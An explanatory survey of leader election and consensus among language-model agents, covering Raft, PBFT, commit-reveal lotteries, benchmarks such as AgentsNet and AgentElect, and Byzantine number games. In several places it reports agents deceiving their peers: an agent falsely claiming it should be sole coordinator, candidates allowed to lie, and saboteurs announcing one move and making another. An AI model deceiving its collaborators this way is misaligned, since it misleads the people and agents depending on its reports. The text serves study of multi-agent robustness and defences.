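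Ongaro and Ousterhout measured the effect of the random timeouts by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster, under conditions chosen to make split votes likely. When every server had the same timeout, choosing a new leader took more than ten seconds. Spreading the timeouts over 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With a spread of 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

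Timeouts have to be much longer than a normal exchange of messages, which is awkward for language models because they can be slow. *S-Bus* (2026) reports about 131 seconds per model step in one agent system. Ordinary software can send the heartbeats instead, but they then show only that an agent's program is running, not that its model is making progress. Some agent systems already use elections of this kind. Aegean, a protocol from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), uses numbered terms, allows at most one leader per term, and starts a new term when the leader becomes unreachable.

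Raft assumes that members may crash but don't lie. A single member that secretly votes for two candidates can give the group two leaders in the same term.

### Taking turns when leaders may lie

In PBFT, the agents take turns as leader in a fixed order, and each leader's term is called a view. In a group of seven, a new leader needs signed reports from five agents to take over, so two dishonest agents can't remove an honest leader by themselves.

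With two bad agents among seven, the group tries at most three leaders before it reaches an honest one. If the order is random, the first leader is bad with probability 2/7, and the first two are both bad with probability 2/7 × 1/6 = 1/21. The expected number of leaders tried is therefore

1 + 2/7 + 1/21 = 4/3.

If a group of n agents, f of them bad, rotates leadership in a random order, it tries (n + 1)/(n − f + 1) leaders on average to reach an honest one, counting the honest one. For seven agents with two bad ones, that is 8/6. Drawing each leader afresh from all seven would raise the average only slightly, to 7/5, but the group could then get a long run of bad leaders. If each bad leader wastes ten minutes before the others give up on it, random rotation delays the group by 3 minutes 20 seconds on average and 20 minutes at worst, provided that honest leaders always finish before the timers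 run out.

Rotation removes leaders that visibly fail to do the job but does little about those that do it badly. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that many agent systems built to tolerate agents that lie vote on one leader's proposal per round. In its example, seven agents each write an answer, and agent 4, whose answer is poor, becomes leader. Agents 4 to 7 vote for that answer and it passes by four to three, although other agents had written better ones.

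An attacker can also use a fixed order to work out which agent to disable next. A random order avoids this, but the group then needs random numbers that no member can control.

### Lotteries and the last member to reveal

An agent may want to lead because, in PBFT for instance, the leader can put one request ahead of another. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) note in *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* that electing the agent with the highest number gives such agents a reason to lie about their numbers. The paper studies choosing the leader by lottery instead.

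Five agents can choose a leader by each picking a number from 0 to 4. They add the numbers and divide the total by five, and the remainder selects the leader. A remainder of 0 selects agent 5, 1 selects agent 4, and so on down to agent 1. The choice is fair as long as at least one agent picks its number at random. If the other four numbers add up to 9, a random fifth number makes the total 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 with equal probability, and each total selects a different agent. The same is true whatever the other four numbers add up to, even if those four agents agreed on them beforehand.

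The honest agent's number has to be truly random, though. If all five agents are copies of one model and pick the same number, the total is always a multiple of five, so agent 5 wins every time.

An agent can also cheat by waiting to see the others' numbers before it picks its own. If the others' numbers add up to 9, agent 5 can pick 1, which brings the total to 10 and makes it the leader. To prevent this, each agent first commits to its number. It appends a long random string to the number, runs the two through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and publishes the result. Without the random string, anyone could try all five possible numbers and see which one matched. Once all the commitments are published, the agents reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks that these match the commitments.

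An agent can copy another agent's commitment, or sealed number, without being able to read it. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1, and the remainder after dividing the sum by two selects the leader. If one agent copies the other's commitment, and later copies what the other reveals, the sum is always even, so the same agent always wins. Abraham and colleagues therefore use a type of commitment that an agent can't usefully derive from another agent's.

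The last agent to reveal can still spoil the lottery. Once the other four have revealed their numbers, agent 5 can work out the result and, if it has lost, pretend to crash. If the group reruns the lottery with agent 5 included, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. Excluding agent 5 from the second lottery removes this advantage, but an ally can still benefit. Two allied agents should win 40% of the time between them. If one can quit whenever both have lost, leaving the other a one-in-four chance in the second lottery, they win 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the time.

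The blockchain Ethereum has this weakness. Its members, called validators, combine their secret contributions into a random seed that determines who will propose later blocks of transactions. The last contributor can reveal or withhold its contribution, so it can choose between two seeds. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) notes that controlling the last k contributions gives a choice of 2ᵏ seeds. With four independent seeds, a candidate with a one-in-five chance under each would win 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. A validator that withholds loses its block reward, but the gain may be worth more. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes a program that lets a validator auction this choice to others.

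### What Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove

Abraham and colleagues deal with the last revealer by not rerunning a failed election. If a number is missing or doesn't match, the honest agents stop and there is no leader. The researchers assume that every agent likes having some leader at least as much as having none, and cares only about who it is. An agent that has lost then gains nothing by spoiling the election.

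An election is fair if every agent is equally likely to win, and it resists a coalition if the coalition's members have no reason to break the rules. If the agents work in lockstep and send their numbers simultaneously, a fair lottery can resist any coalition smaller than the whole group. If messages can take any length of time, no fair election can resist a coalition of half the agents or more, unless cryptography limits what the coalition can compute.

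The proof starts with two agents that take turns sending messages. The result is undecided at first and decided by the end, so at some point one agent's coin flip decides it. If that agent prefers the other result, it can pretend the coin landed the other way. A larger group can be split into two halves, with the members of each half acting together as one of the two agents.

A fair election is possible against any coalition smaller than half the group if every agent can message every other. Each agent splits its number into shares and gives one to every member. A coalition holds too few shares to work out the honest agents' numbers early, while the honest majority holds enough to settle the result. With cryptographic commitments, a fair election can resist any coalition smaller than the whole group, even when delays are unlimited, except for a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography.

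These results are weak because they rely on the threat of having no leader. An agent that wants the group to have no leader can spoil every election, so the theorems don't cover Byzantine members. An honest agent that crashes before revealing its number also spoils the election. If the group tries again after a failed election, as most real groups would, failure is no longer a punishment, and the last agent to reveal can again withhold its number to get another election.

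The agents must also know how many members there are, because on a ring of unknown size, one agent can pretend to be several. If one of five agents invents five more members, it holds six of the ten places and wins the election 60% of the time instead of 20%.

A 2013 version of the paper included a lottery for rings with unlimited delays and claimed that it resisted any coalition smaller than half the group. Yifrach and Mansour disproved this claim in *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (2018). Their own protocol for rings resists coalitions of up to roughly the square root of the group's size.

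### Making it useless to withhold

One better lottery is a knockout tournament, which still produces a leader but gives no agent a reason to withhold its number. The agents pair off, and each pair tosses a coin using commitments. An agent that fails to reveal its number loses the toss, so withholding can only help its opponent. The winners pair off again until one remains, which takes three rounds with eight agents. ABFER's *Game Theoretic Protocols inspired by Blockchains* (2021) describes the goal as preventing even a coalition of most members from raising its own chance of winning or lowering an honest member's, and notes that this kind of tournament achieves it. The agents need a shared channel and a deadline for revealing their numbers, and even an honest agent is eliminated if it misses the deadline.

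Another remedy is a verifiable random function. Each agent combines its secret key with a public input, such as the number of the election, to produce a random-looking number and a proof that others can check with its public key. Each key gives only one valid number for each input, so an agent can't choose its number or lie about it. The lowest number wins. An agent can withhold a number it dislikes, but this only removes it from the election. Ethereum's participants also contribute unique signatures that they can't choose, but Ethereum mixes these into one seed, so withholding one changes the result for everyone. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira et al., 2026) credits the blockchain Algorand with eliminating the last-revealer attack by using verifiable random functions.

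The agents must register their keys before anyone knows the public input. Otherwise, a candidate could generate thousands of keys and register the one that gives it the lowest number.

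## How language-model teams elect leaders and work under them

In Raft and in the lotteries, a fixed rule picks the leader. Researchers have also asked language-model agents to elect a leader by writing to each other, without telling them how to choose. The stronger models of 2025 usually managed this in groups of up to 16. It is less clear that a leader helps a team do its work.

### Electing a leader by conversation

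*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) puts copies of one model in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent has a unique name, knows the size of the group and can write only to its neighbours. The agents have to end up with exactly one leader, but their instructions don't include a method for choosing it. All agents write at the same time, and each reads its neighbours' messages in the next round. After the last round, software asks every agent whether it is the leader. The group succeeds if exactly one answers "Yes".

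The group gets 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two agents that are farthest apart. This is enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. For example, if four agents form a chain, D is 3 and they get seven rounds.

A simple rule would solve the task in time. Every agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard. After three rounds Dee has heard of Ann, so everyone except Ann answers "No". But the agents first have to agree on a rule. If Ann and Bob use the alphabet while Cal and Dee choose whoever draws the highest number, they can end up with two leaders or none.

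The benchmark also has a consensus task, in which all the agents must give the same answer, 0 or 1. The shares of runs in which each model succeeded were:

| Model | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 99% |
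| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 69% |

The researchers ran each model at least once on each of 27 networks, so a score of 96% may reflect a single failure, and small differences between the top scores mean little.

At the bottom of the table, Llama 4 Scout did no better after all its rounds of discussion than agents that answer at random without talking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse. If each of n agents independently answers "Yes" with probability 1/n, exactly one does so with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 42% for four agents and 38% for 16.

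The consensus task is easier than consensus as theorists define it, because no agent is faulty and the agents have no starting values, so the validity condition doesn't exclude any answer. Copies of a model that all answer 0 by default pass without exchanging a message. An election requires one copy to answer differently from all the others, which is hard for identical agents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50 points lower on election than on consensus. The election task is still lenient in that a group passes if exactly one agent answers "Yes", even if the others couldn't name the leader.

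For larger groups, Grötschla and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its success rate fell steadily as the network grew from 20 agents to 100, and was close to zero on every task at 100 agents. This model already failed three in ten elections in small networks, so its results don't show at what size Gemini 2.5 Flash or a 2026 model would fail.

The transcripts show that some groups failed because they agreed on a strategy with too few rounds left to carry it out. In other groups, an agent settled on a strategy in its private reasoning and followed it to the end without telling its neighbours.

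Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them. In another of the benchmark's tasks, four agents had to choose coordinators so that every link in the network had a coordinator on at least one end. All four could write to each other, and three had agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, told the others that every link ran through it and that it should be the only coordinator. Two of them accepted this and stood down, although their own lists of neighbours showed that the claim was false. The third noticed the contradiction but had no round left in which to object.

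An agent running on o4-mini came closer to a textbook algorithm. In a task where neighbours had to join different groups, it announced "PRIORITY: 42" and asked its neighbours for their numbers, planning to use them to decide who chose first. One neighbour worked out the plan from that message alone. But two others picked the same number, 17, and at least two agents ended up choosing groups by guessing what their neighbours would do. GPT-4o also gave 42 in most of its attempts at a random number.

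Newer models also have trouble coordinating. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on long team tasks. The tasks that needed close coordination were among the hardest, with success rates between 0% and 50% depending on the model. Late planning was probably a problem only for the oldest model, DeepSeek R1-70B. It sent its first message in round 5 on average, after a plan would have been most useful, while the newer models sent theirs in round 1 or 2.

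Giving the agents parts of a known algorithm helps some models more than others. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) tested this on tasks where agents mainly coordinate with their neighbours. Llama agents did better with every form of guidance than with the plain AgentsNet set-up, but most forms made no significant difference for Qwen agents. An engineer who already has the algorithm can avoid this variation between models by running it in ordinary software.

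Sometimes a leader emerges without an election. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents had to find the largest value in data spread among them, and nearly all sent their messages to agent 0 without being told to. Its number made it an obvious choice, but there is no sign that it was better suited to the job. Teams that chose a sensible communication pattern could still fail, and success rates across the benchmark fell as teams grew, dropping sharply beyond 20 agents.

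### What happens when agents can see each other's model names

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from elections with newer open-weight models. The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and sent a message to two others of its choice. Software counted the votes, and the election ended when one candidate had at least 75% of them (7 of 9, 9 of 12 or 19 of 25). A group failed if no candidate reached that share within 20 rounds.

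The leader's job is to speak to humans for the group. There is no correct choice of leader, and no agent benefits from a particular candidate winning. When the agents couldn't see which models the others ran on, at least 99% of elections succeeded at every group size. This set-up is easier than AgentsNet's in some ways, because any agent can write to any other and software counts the votes.

The researchers then told the agents which family each of them belonged to and changed nothing else. They ran each setting 50 times with families of equal size and 50 times with one family larger than the rest. The combined results for elections were:

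| Agents | Success, names hidden | Success, names shown | Rounds, hidden | Rounds, shown | Tokens, hidden | Tokens, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 91,000 | 161,000 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 114,000 | 208,000 |
| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 216,000 | 403,000 |

Showing the names made elections take about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that the models generate and that largely determine the cost. The paper's headline figure, a fall in success from 96% to 81%, also covers a second game, in which the agents repeatedly had to agree on a member to remove. In elections alone, success fell from 99% to 89% on average. Showing the names reduced success more in the second game, from about 83% to 50% in groups of 12.

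Showing the names divided the groups into factions. To measure this, the researchers recorded how often an agent that received a message voted the same way as the sender in the next round. An algorithm used these rates to sort the agents into clusters, which the researchers compared with the model families. A score of 0 means the clusters and families overlapped no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they matched perfectly. Elections scored between 0.02 and 0.08 with names hidden and between 0.24 and 0.53 with names shown.

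To test whether agents from one family cluster because they write alike and find each other persuasive, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent saw a false label for itself and its peers. The clusters matched the false labels (scores of 0.18 to 0.35) more closely than the true families (0.04 to 0.18). Meaningless labels such as "teal" and "coral" also produced factions, so the reputations of the model families can't fully explain the effect. In one run, a Qwen agent that had been told it was Gemma described the election as "a race between the Qwen-led coalition and a unified GPT front".

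Models are often wrong about which model family they belong to. In tests, they named their family correctly 35% of the time when the prompt gave no label, and they repeated a false label 78% of the time when the prompt included one.

A 75% threshold lets a united minority block an election. Nine agents in three equal families, for example, need seven votes to elect a leader, but any two families have only six between them. Raft's members don't have this problem because each votes for the first eligible candidate that requests its vote.

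Del Giudice and colleagues also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. When names were visible, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with 12. These figures count a failed election as a wrong answer.

The models in these experiments were fairly small, and larger ones may be less prone to factions. But hiding the names has almost no downside. The software that runs the team can still record which model each agent uses, for instance to make sure the group is diverse.

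### Electing a leader with a policy

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the election winner led well, which the AgentsNet and model-name elections did not. In its simulation, AgentElect, eight agents share a stock of up to 100 units, like fish in a lake, for at most six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to 100 units. The simulation ends early if the stock gets too low.

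Four of the agents are candidates. At the start of each cycle, each candidate writes a policy for managing the stock, and the other four agents vote. The candidate with the most votes leads for that cycle, and everyone sees its policy. Each agent then decides privately how much to take and doesn't have to follow the policy.

The candidates' prompts give them different personalities. An altruistic candidate puts the group's catch before its own, a prosocial one cares about both, an individualistic one cares mainly about its own, and a competitive one wants to do better than the others. Voters strongly preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

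The researchers measured welfare as the total amount the group harvested before the simulation ended. A group that takes the whole stock in the first cycle scores 100. Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a single permanent leader.

The comparison with permanent leaders flatters elections, because the researchers gave some groups a bad leader on purpose. In groups running on GPT-4o with instructions to be honest, the average harvests were:

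| Type of group | Average harvest |
|---|---|
| No leader | 118 |
| Elected leader | 179 |
| Permanent leader, average of all four characters | 167 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 |

Voting did better than picking a permanent leader at random from the four characters, but worse than appointing a prosocial leader. Elections help here by keeping a group from being stuck with a bad leader when nobody knows beforehand which candidates are good.

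Part of the 55.4% gain may come from who was in the groups rather than from having a leader. Half the members of a group with elections were candidates, and some of their characters made them take very little. Leaderless groups had only ordinary members. The group with a permanent prosocial leader is better evidence that leadership itself helps, because it had seven ordinary members and still harvested nearly twice as much as a group with no leader.

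Elections did little good when the candidates were poor choices and could lie. In one setting, the prompt allowed deception, and the candidates were one prosocial agent, two individualistic ones and one competitive one. GPT-4o groups with elected leaders harvested 122 units on average, against 118 for leaderless groups under the same instructions, and only one run in ten lasted all six cycles. When the same types of candidates were honest, the average was 171. The models in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are old by now, and newer ones might be better at lying or spotting lies.

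### Whether working teams need a coordinator

Teams that write software or plan projects usually have an appointed coordinator, if they have one at all. Experiments on whether a coordinator helps seem to disagree, largely because "centralised" has meant different things in different studies.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 20 small programming tasks among up to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). In one, each agent knew its tasks from the start. In the other, the agents chose their own tasks and discussed who would do what. The researchers measured speedup, the time one agent needs for the whole job divided by the time the team needs.

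Even a perfectly organised team can't always work much faster than one agent, because some tasks have to wait for others. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of N agents to

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if 20% can. The experiment included all three kinds of job. The median speedup was 1.36 when agents had assigned tasks and 0.88 when they organised themselves, so the typical self-organising team took about 14% longer than a single agent.

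The self-organising agents edited the same files at once, overwrote finished work and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task in the first round and began writing different versions of it. One Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked. The median number of failed tests was 19 for self-organising teams and 4 for teams with assigned tasks. The published speedups may overstate how fast self-organising teams were, because the researchers repeated runs that didn't finish in time, and all 91 repeats were of self-organising teams.

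Self-organising teams coped better with slow members because a faster agent could pick up unclaimed work. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.4 seconds after the average one, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned tasks.

The "centralised" teams in this experiment had no leader, however. Before the work began, a program with a complete list of the dependencies between tasks assigned each chain of dependent tasks to one agent. The result shows the value of a good division of labour supplied in advance, whereas a language model leading a team has to work out the division itself and may get it wrong.

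Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of leader in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 agents analysed data, fixed bugs and extended a code library. Teams in which one agent assigned work to the other four averaged 70% accuracy, while teams of equals averaged 74%. The standard errors were four or five points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the teams with a leader showed no sign of the large advantage that came from assigning tasks by program.

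The best design in the study, LATTE, was a mixture and reached 80%. A lead agent keeps a shared chart of the tasks, their dependencies and who is doing what. Workers can claim any ready task and propose new ones they discover. The lead decides whether to accept changes to the plan, takes tasks back from stalled agents and orders extra checks on risky work. LATTE also used far fewer tokens than the alternatives, probably in part because it activates workers only when they have something to do.

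*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports a stronger result against coordinators. Teams of 16 agents wrote answers to invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In the centralised version, agent 0 read the problem and gave every other agent a role, and they all worked in parallel. In the sequential version, the agents worked one at a time in a fixed order. Each saw all the earlier agents' finished work, then chose its own role or decided it had nothing to add.

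GPT-5.4 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Sequential teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.875, 14% higher than centralised teams, which scored 0.767. The gap was about 12% for the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

This doesn't show that the coordinator was the problem, because the last agent in a sequential team can read 15 finished contributions and fill the gaps, while agents working in parallel can't see what the others are writing. A fairer test would let a coordinator hand out the jobs one at a time and pass on the finished work. The sequential method is also slow, since the 16 agents have to work one after another. The agents also weren't entirely free to organise themselves, because the experimenter had fixed their order.

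The results of Dochkina's smaller pilot agree with those of the programming experiment. Eight GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 0.503 when they chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only the group's roles on earlier tasks. They scored 0.640 with a coordinator and 0.724 in sequence. Agents that choose simultaneously tend to duplicate each other's work, and either having a coordinator or taking turns prevents that.

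Stronger models seem to need less structure. In a separate comparison, letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% over fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Even GLM-5 did better when its agents worked in sequence than when they worked under a coordinator, so a weaker model may benefit from fixed roles but not from a coordinator.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt told them to form teams and work together, and a second also specified the kinds of team, such as programmers and play-testers. A third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

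The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human could follow. Naming a CEO wasn't enough to make the agents produce a good game, but with every game this bad, the experiment can't reveal much about whether a CEO improves them.

The agents worked together in clearly different ways depending on the model. Anthropic tracked pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but most were never added to the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and got most of their pull requests accepted.

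Many of the early clashes happened because agents made the same choices. In a trial version where all the agents started at once, 18 of 30 gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A coordinator could prevent this by assigning names, but a few lines of software could do the same.

A leader matters less when agents don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave a group of 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The group had no leader, though a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were in places where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. In the code that both searched, the two methods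 found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to.

When tasks depend on each other, LATTE's division of powers looks more promising than either a boss who assigns everything or a team of equals. But only the lead can approve changes to the plan or mark another agent's task as finished, so a mistaken lead can mislead the whole team. LATTE regularly checks for stalled workers and reports them to the lead. If the lead itself stalls, the team needs a procedure like Raft's to replace it.

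## Whether language-model agents agree by talking

Agents without a leader can try to reach a decision by discussing it. Small open-weight models often fail at this, even when every agent is honest and has no preferred outcome. The stronger models of 2026 do much better, but they can still fail to agree if each agent talks mainly to a few close neighbours. In the simplest experiments, ordinary software applying a one-line rule would have produced agreement at once.

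### The number game

Berdoz and colleagues gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one of these numbers. It did not matter which. In each round, all agents proposed a number at the same time, with a few sentences of public reasoning. They then saw all the proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

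A game ends in valid consensus if it stops with all the honest agents holding the same number and at least one of them started with that number. If it stops in any other state, the consensus is invalid. If time runs out, there is no consensus.

The researchers ran 600 games without any Byzantine agents, using groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models from 2025. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

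The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The Byzantine agents could propose any number, give false reasons for it and adapt to what the others did, but they couldn't equivocate, impersonate other agents or block messages. Even one made valid consensus much rarer. Most of the failed games ran out of time. The Byzantine agents seldom tricked a group into stopping on a bad number or while honest agents still disagreed.

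### What a fixed rule would do

Every agent in this game sees the same messages, so the agents could agree in one round by following a fixed rule. Each agent would announce its starting number and then adopt the median, or the lower of the two middle numbers if there is an even number of agents. If eight honest agents start with 7, 11, 18, 23, 31, 36, 40 and 48, they all adopt 23. With no Byzantine agents, this rule always produces valid consensus.

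The rule would also bring the honest agents to the same number if some agents were Byzantine, because those agents can't send different numbers to different agents. The median might be a Byzantine agent's number, which the researchers would count as invalid. No rule can prevent this when all the starting numbers differ, because a Byzantine agent that announces 23 and then behaves well looks exactly like an honest agent that started with 23.

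The prompt didn't include a rule like this. It instructed agents to look at what most of the others were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. This is little help in the first round, when often no number is more popular than the rest. Suppose two agents start with 10 and 40. If each adopts the other's number, they still disagree. If both choose the midpoint, they agree on 25, which is invalid because neither started with it. The agents understand the goal and may be trying to cooperate, but the goal doesn't determine what each of them should do next, as a procedure would for every possible set of messages.

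The vote to stop is another obstacle. The game ends only if at least two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, which means eight of 12 when there are eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones. The Byzantine agents are told that voting to continue is usually best. If all four vote to continue, every honest agent has to vote to stop in the same round. The same is true with three Byzantine agents, because two-thirds of 11 is more than seven. One hesitant honest agent can therefore keep the game going until time runs out, even if all eight hold the same number.

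This can't be the whole explanation. With one Byzantine agent, six of the eight honest votes are enough, and success had already fallen sharply.

The instructions may have made agents more hesitant to vote to stop. They told honest agents that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", but elsewhere said that only the honest agents had to match. An agent that took the first statement literally would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent was proposing a different value.

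### Warning agents about traitors

In some of the games without Byzantine agents, the prompt warned that the network might contain them. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of the games with this warning and 75.4% of those without it, and took about twice as long when warned. The total of 600 games implies about 150 for each version of the prompt, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

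The experiment may overstate the effect of a warning about traitors, though, because the other version of the prompt said that all the agents were honest and added "trust them!" A prompt that didn't mention traitors at all might give a result anywhere between the two.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game called the Stag Hunt. Four agents each send a one-word message, then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3, and one that chooses stag gets nothing if any other agent chooses hare.

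The researchers limited who could see these messages. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the central agent saw every word and the others saw only the central agent's. They told some groups about the limits and hid the messages from other groups without saying so. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents chose stag:

| Messages visible | Agents told | Agents not told |
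|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Neighbours' only (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Through a central agent (star) | 0% | 80% |

Telling agents about the limits did a great deal of harm, though missing messages did little by themselves. El Mir and colleagues suspect that being told made the agents worry about what the unseen players intended. Something else must explain part of the difference, because groups that saw every message also did better with the second prompt, which left out both the limits and the number of players.

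Making agents more trusting isn't a good solution if there really are traitors. When one agent always announced "stag" and then chose hare, the others still chose stag half the time, even though they could no longer earn anything by doing so. A designer can avoid this trade-off by having software limit what a traitor can do, so safety doesn't depend on how suspicious the agents are.

### Discarding extreme numbers

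Anand and Pappas tested a defence of this kind. They used 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, in a similar number game. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, so the agents didn't have to vote to stop. A run succeeded if all the honest agents had the same number at the end, even if no agent had started with it. The researchers told some of the Byzantine agents to pull the group towards 50 and others to pull it towards 0.

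With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones, but free conversation often failed to produce agreement when there were only two. With six, the honest agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The defence is a filter from the classical theory. Before an agent sees the proposals, software sorts them and removes the f highest and the f lowest. Suppose f = 2 and the proposals are

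0, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 50.

The filter removes 0, 12, 20 and 50, so the agent sees only 14, 15 and 17. If the 0 and the 50 came from Byzantine agents, the filter has also removed two honest agents' numbers, but the average of the remaining three is 15.3, close to the honest agents' average of 15.6. Without the filter, the average would be 18.3.

In the main experiment, with 30 trials per setting, the filter raised the success rate to nearly 100%. A smaller experiment varied the temperature:

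| Temperature | No Byzantine agents | Two | Two, with filter | Four | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. In other batches, unfiltered groups with two Byzantine agents succeeded up to 70% of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be noise.

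A cleverer Byzantine agent would avoid extreme numbers. Suppose the honest agents still propose 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20, but the two Byzantine agents propose 16 and 18. The filter now leaves 15, 16 and 17, so one Byzantine number gets through. It can't do much harm, because it lies between two numbers from honest agents.

This is always the case if f is large enough. With f = 2, any surviving number has at least two others at or above it and at least two at or below it. If the survivor is Byzantine, only one other number is Byzantine, so at least one number on each side is honest. The same counting works for any f.

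Byzantine agents can still influence the result within the honest range. If both propose 20, the filter leaves 15, 17 and 20, whose average is 17.3. That is harmless in a game where any number is acceptable, but it could matter if the agents were setting a price. Byzantine agents could also change their numbers every round to keep the honest ones from settling. The Byzantine agents in this experiment didn't know about the filter, so a success rate near 100% is probably too optimistic against a real attacker.

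A designer rarely knows how many members are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas set f to 6 when the true number was zero, two or four. The filtered groups agreed in all ten trials in each case, while the unfiltered groups agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively.

The filter helped even when every agent was honest, which suggests that it does more than keep out liars. Removing six numbers from each end of a list of 15 leaves only the middle three, which are usually close together. The software has then made most of the decision, and the model only has to pick from those three, which is almost the same as telling every agent to take the median.

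In the classical proofs, each agent also follows a fixed rule for using the remaining numbers, such as averaging them. Anand and Pappas left this step to the language model, so the proofs don't guarantee that their groups will agree, and one of the filtered groups at temperature 0.7 didn't. Having software do this step too would remove the risk, but there would then be no reason to use a language model for it.

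### Filtering when agents hear only their neighbours

Discarding extreme numbers is riskier if agents don't hear from the whole group. Suppose one camp of agents holds 10 and another holds 40. If no agent hears from more than f agents in the other camp, every agent discards the other camp's numbers as extremes, and neither camp ever changes its number.

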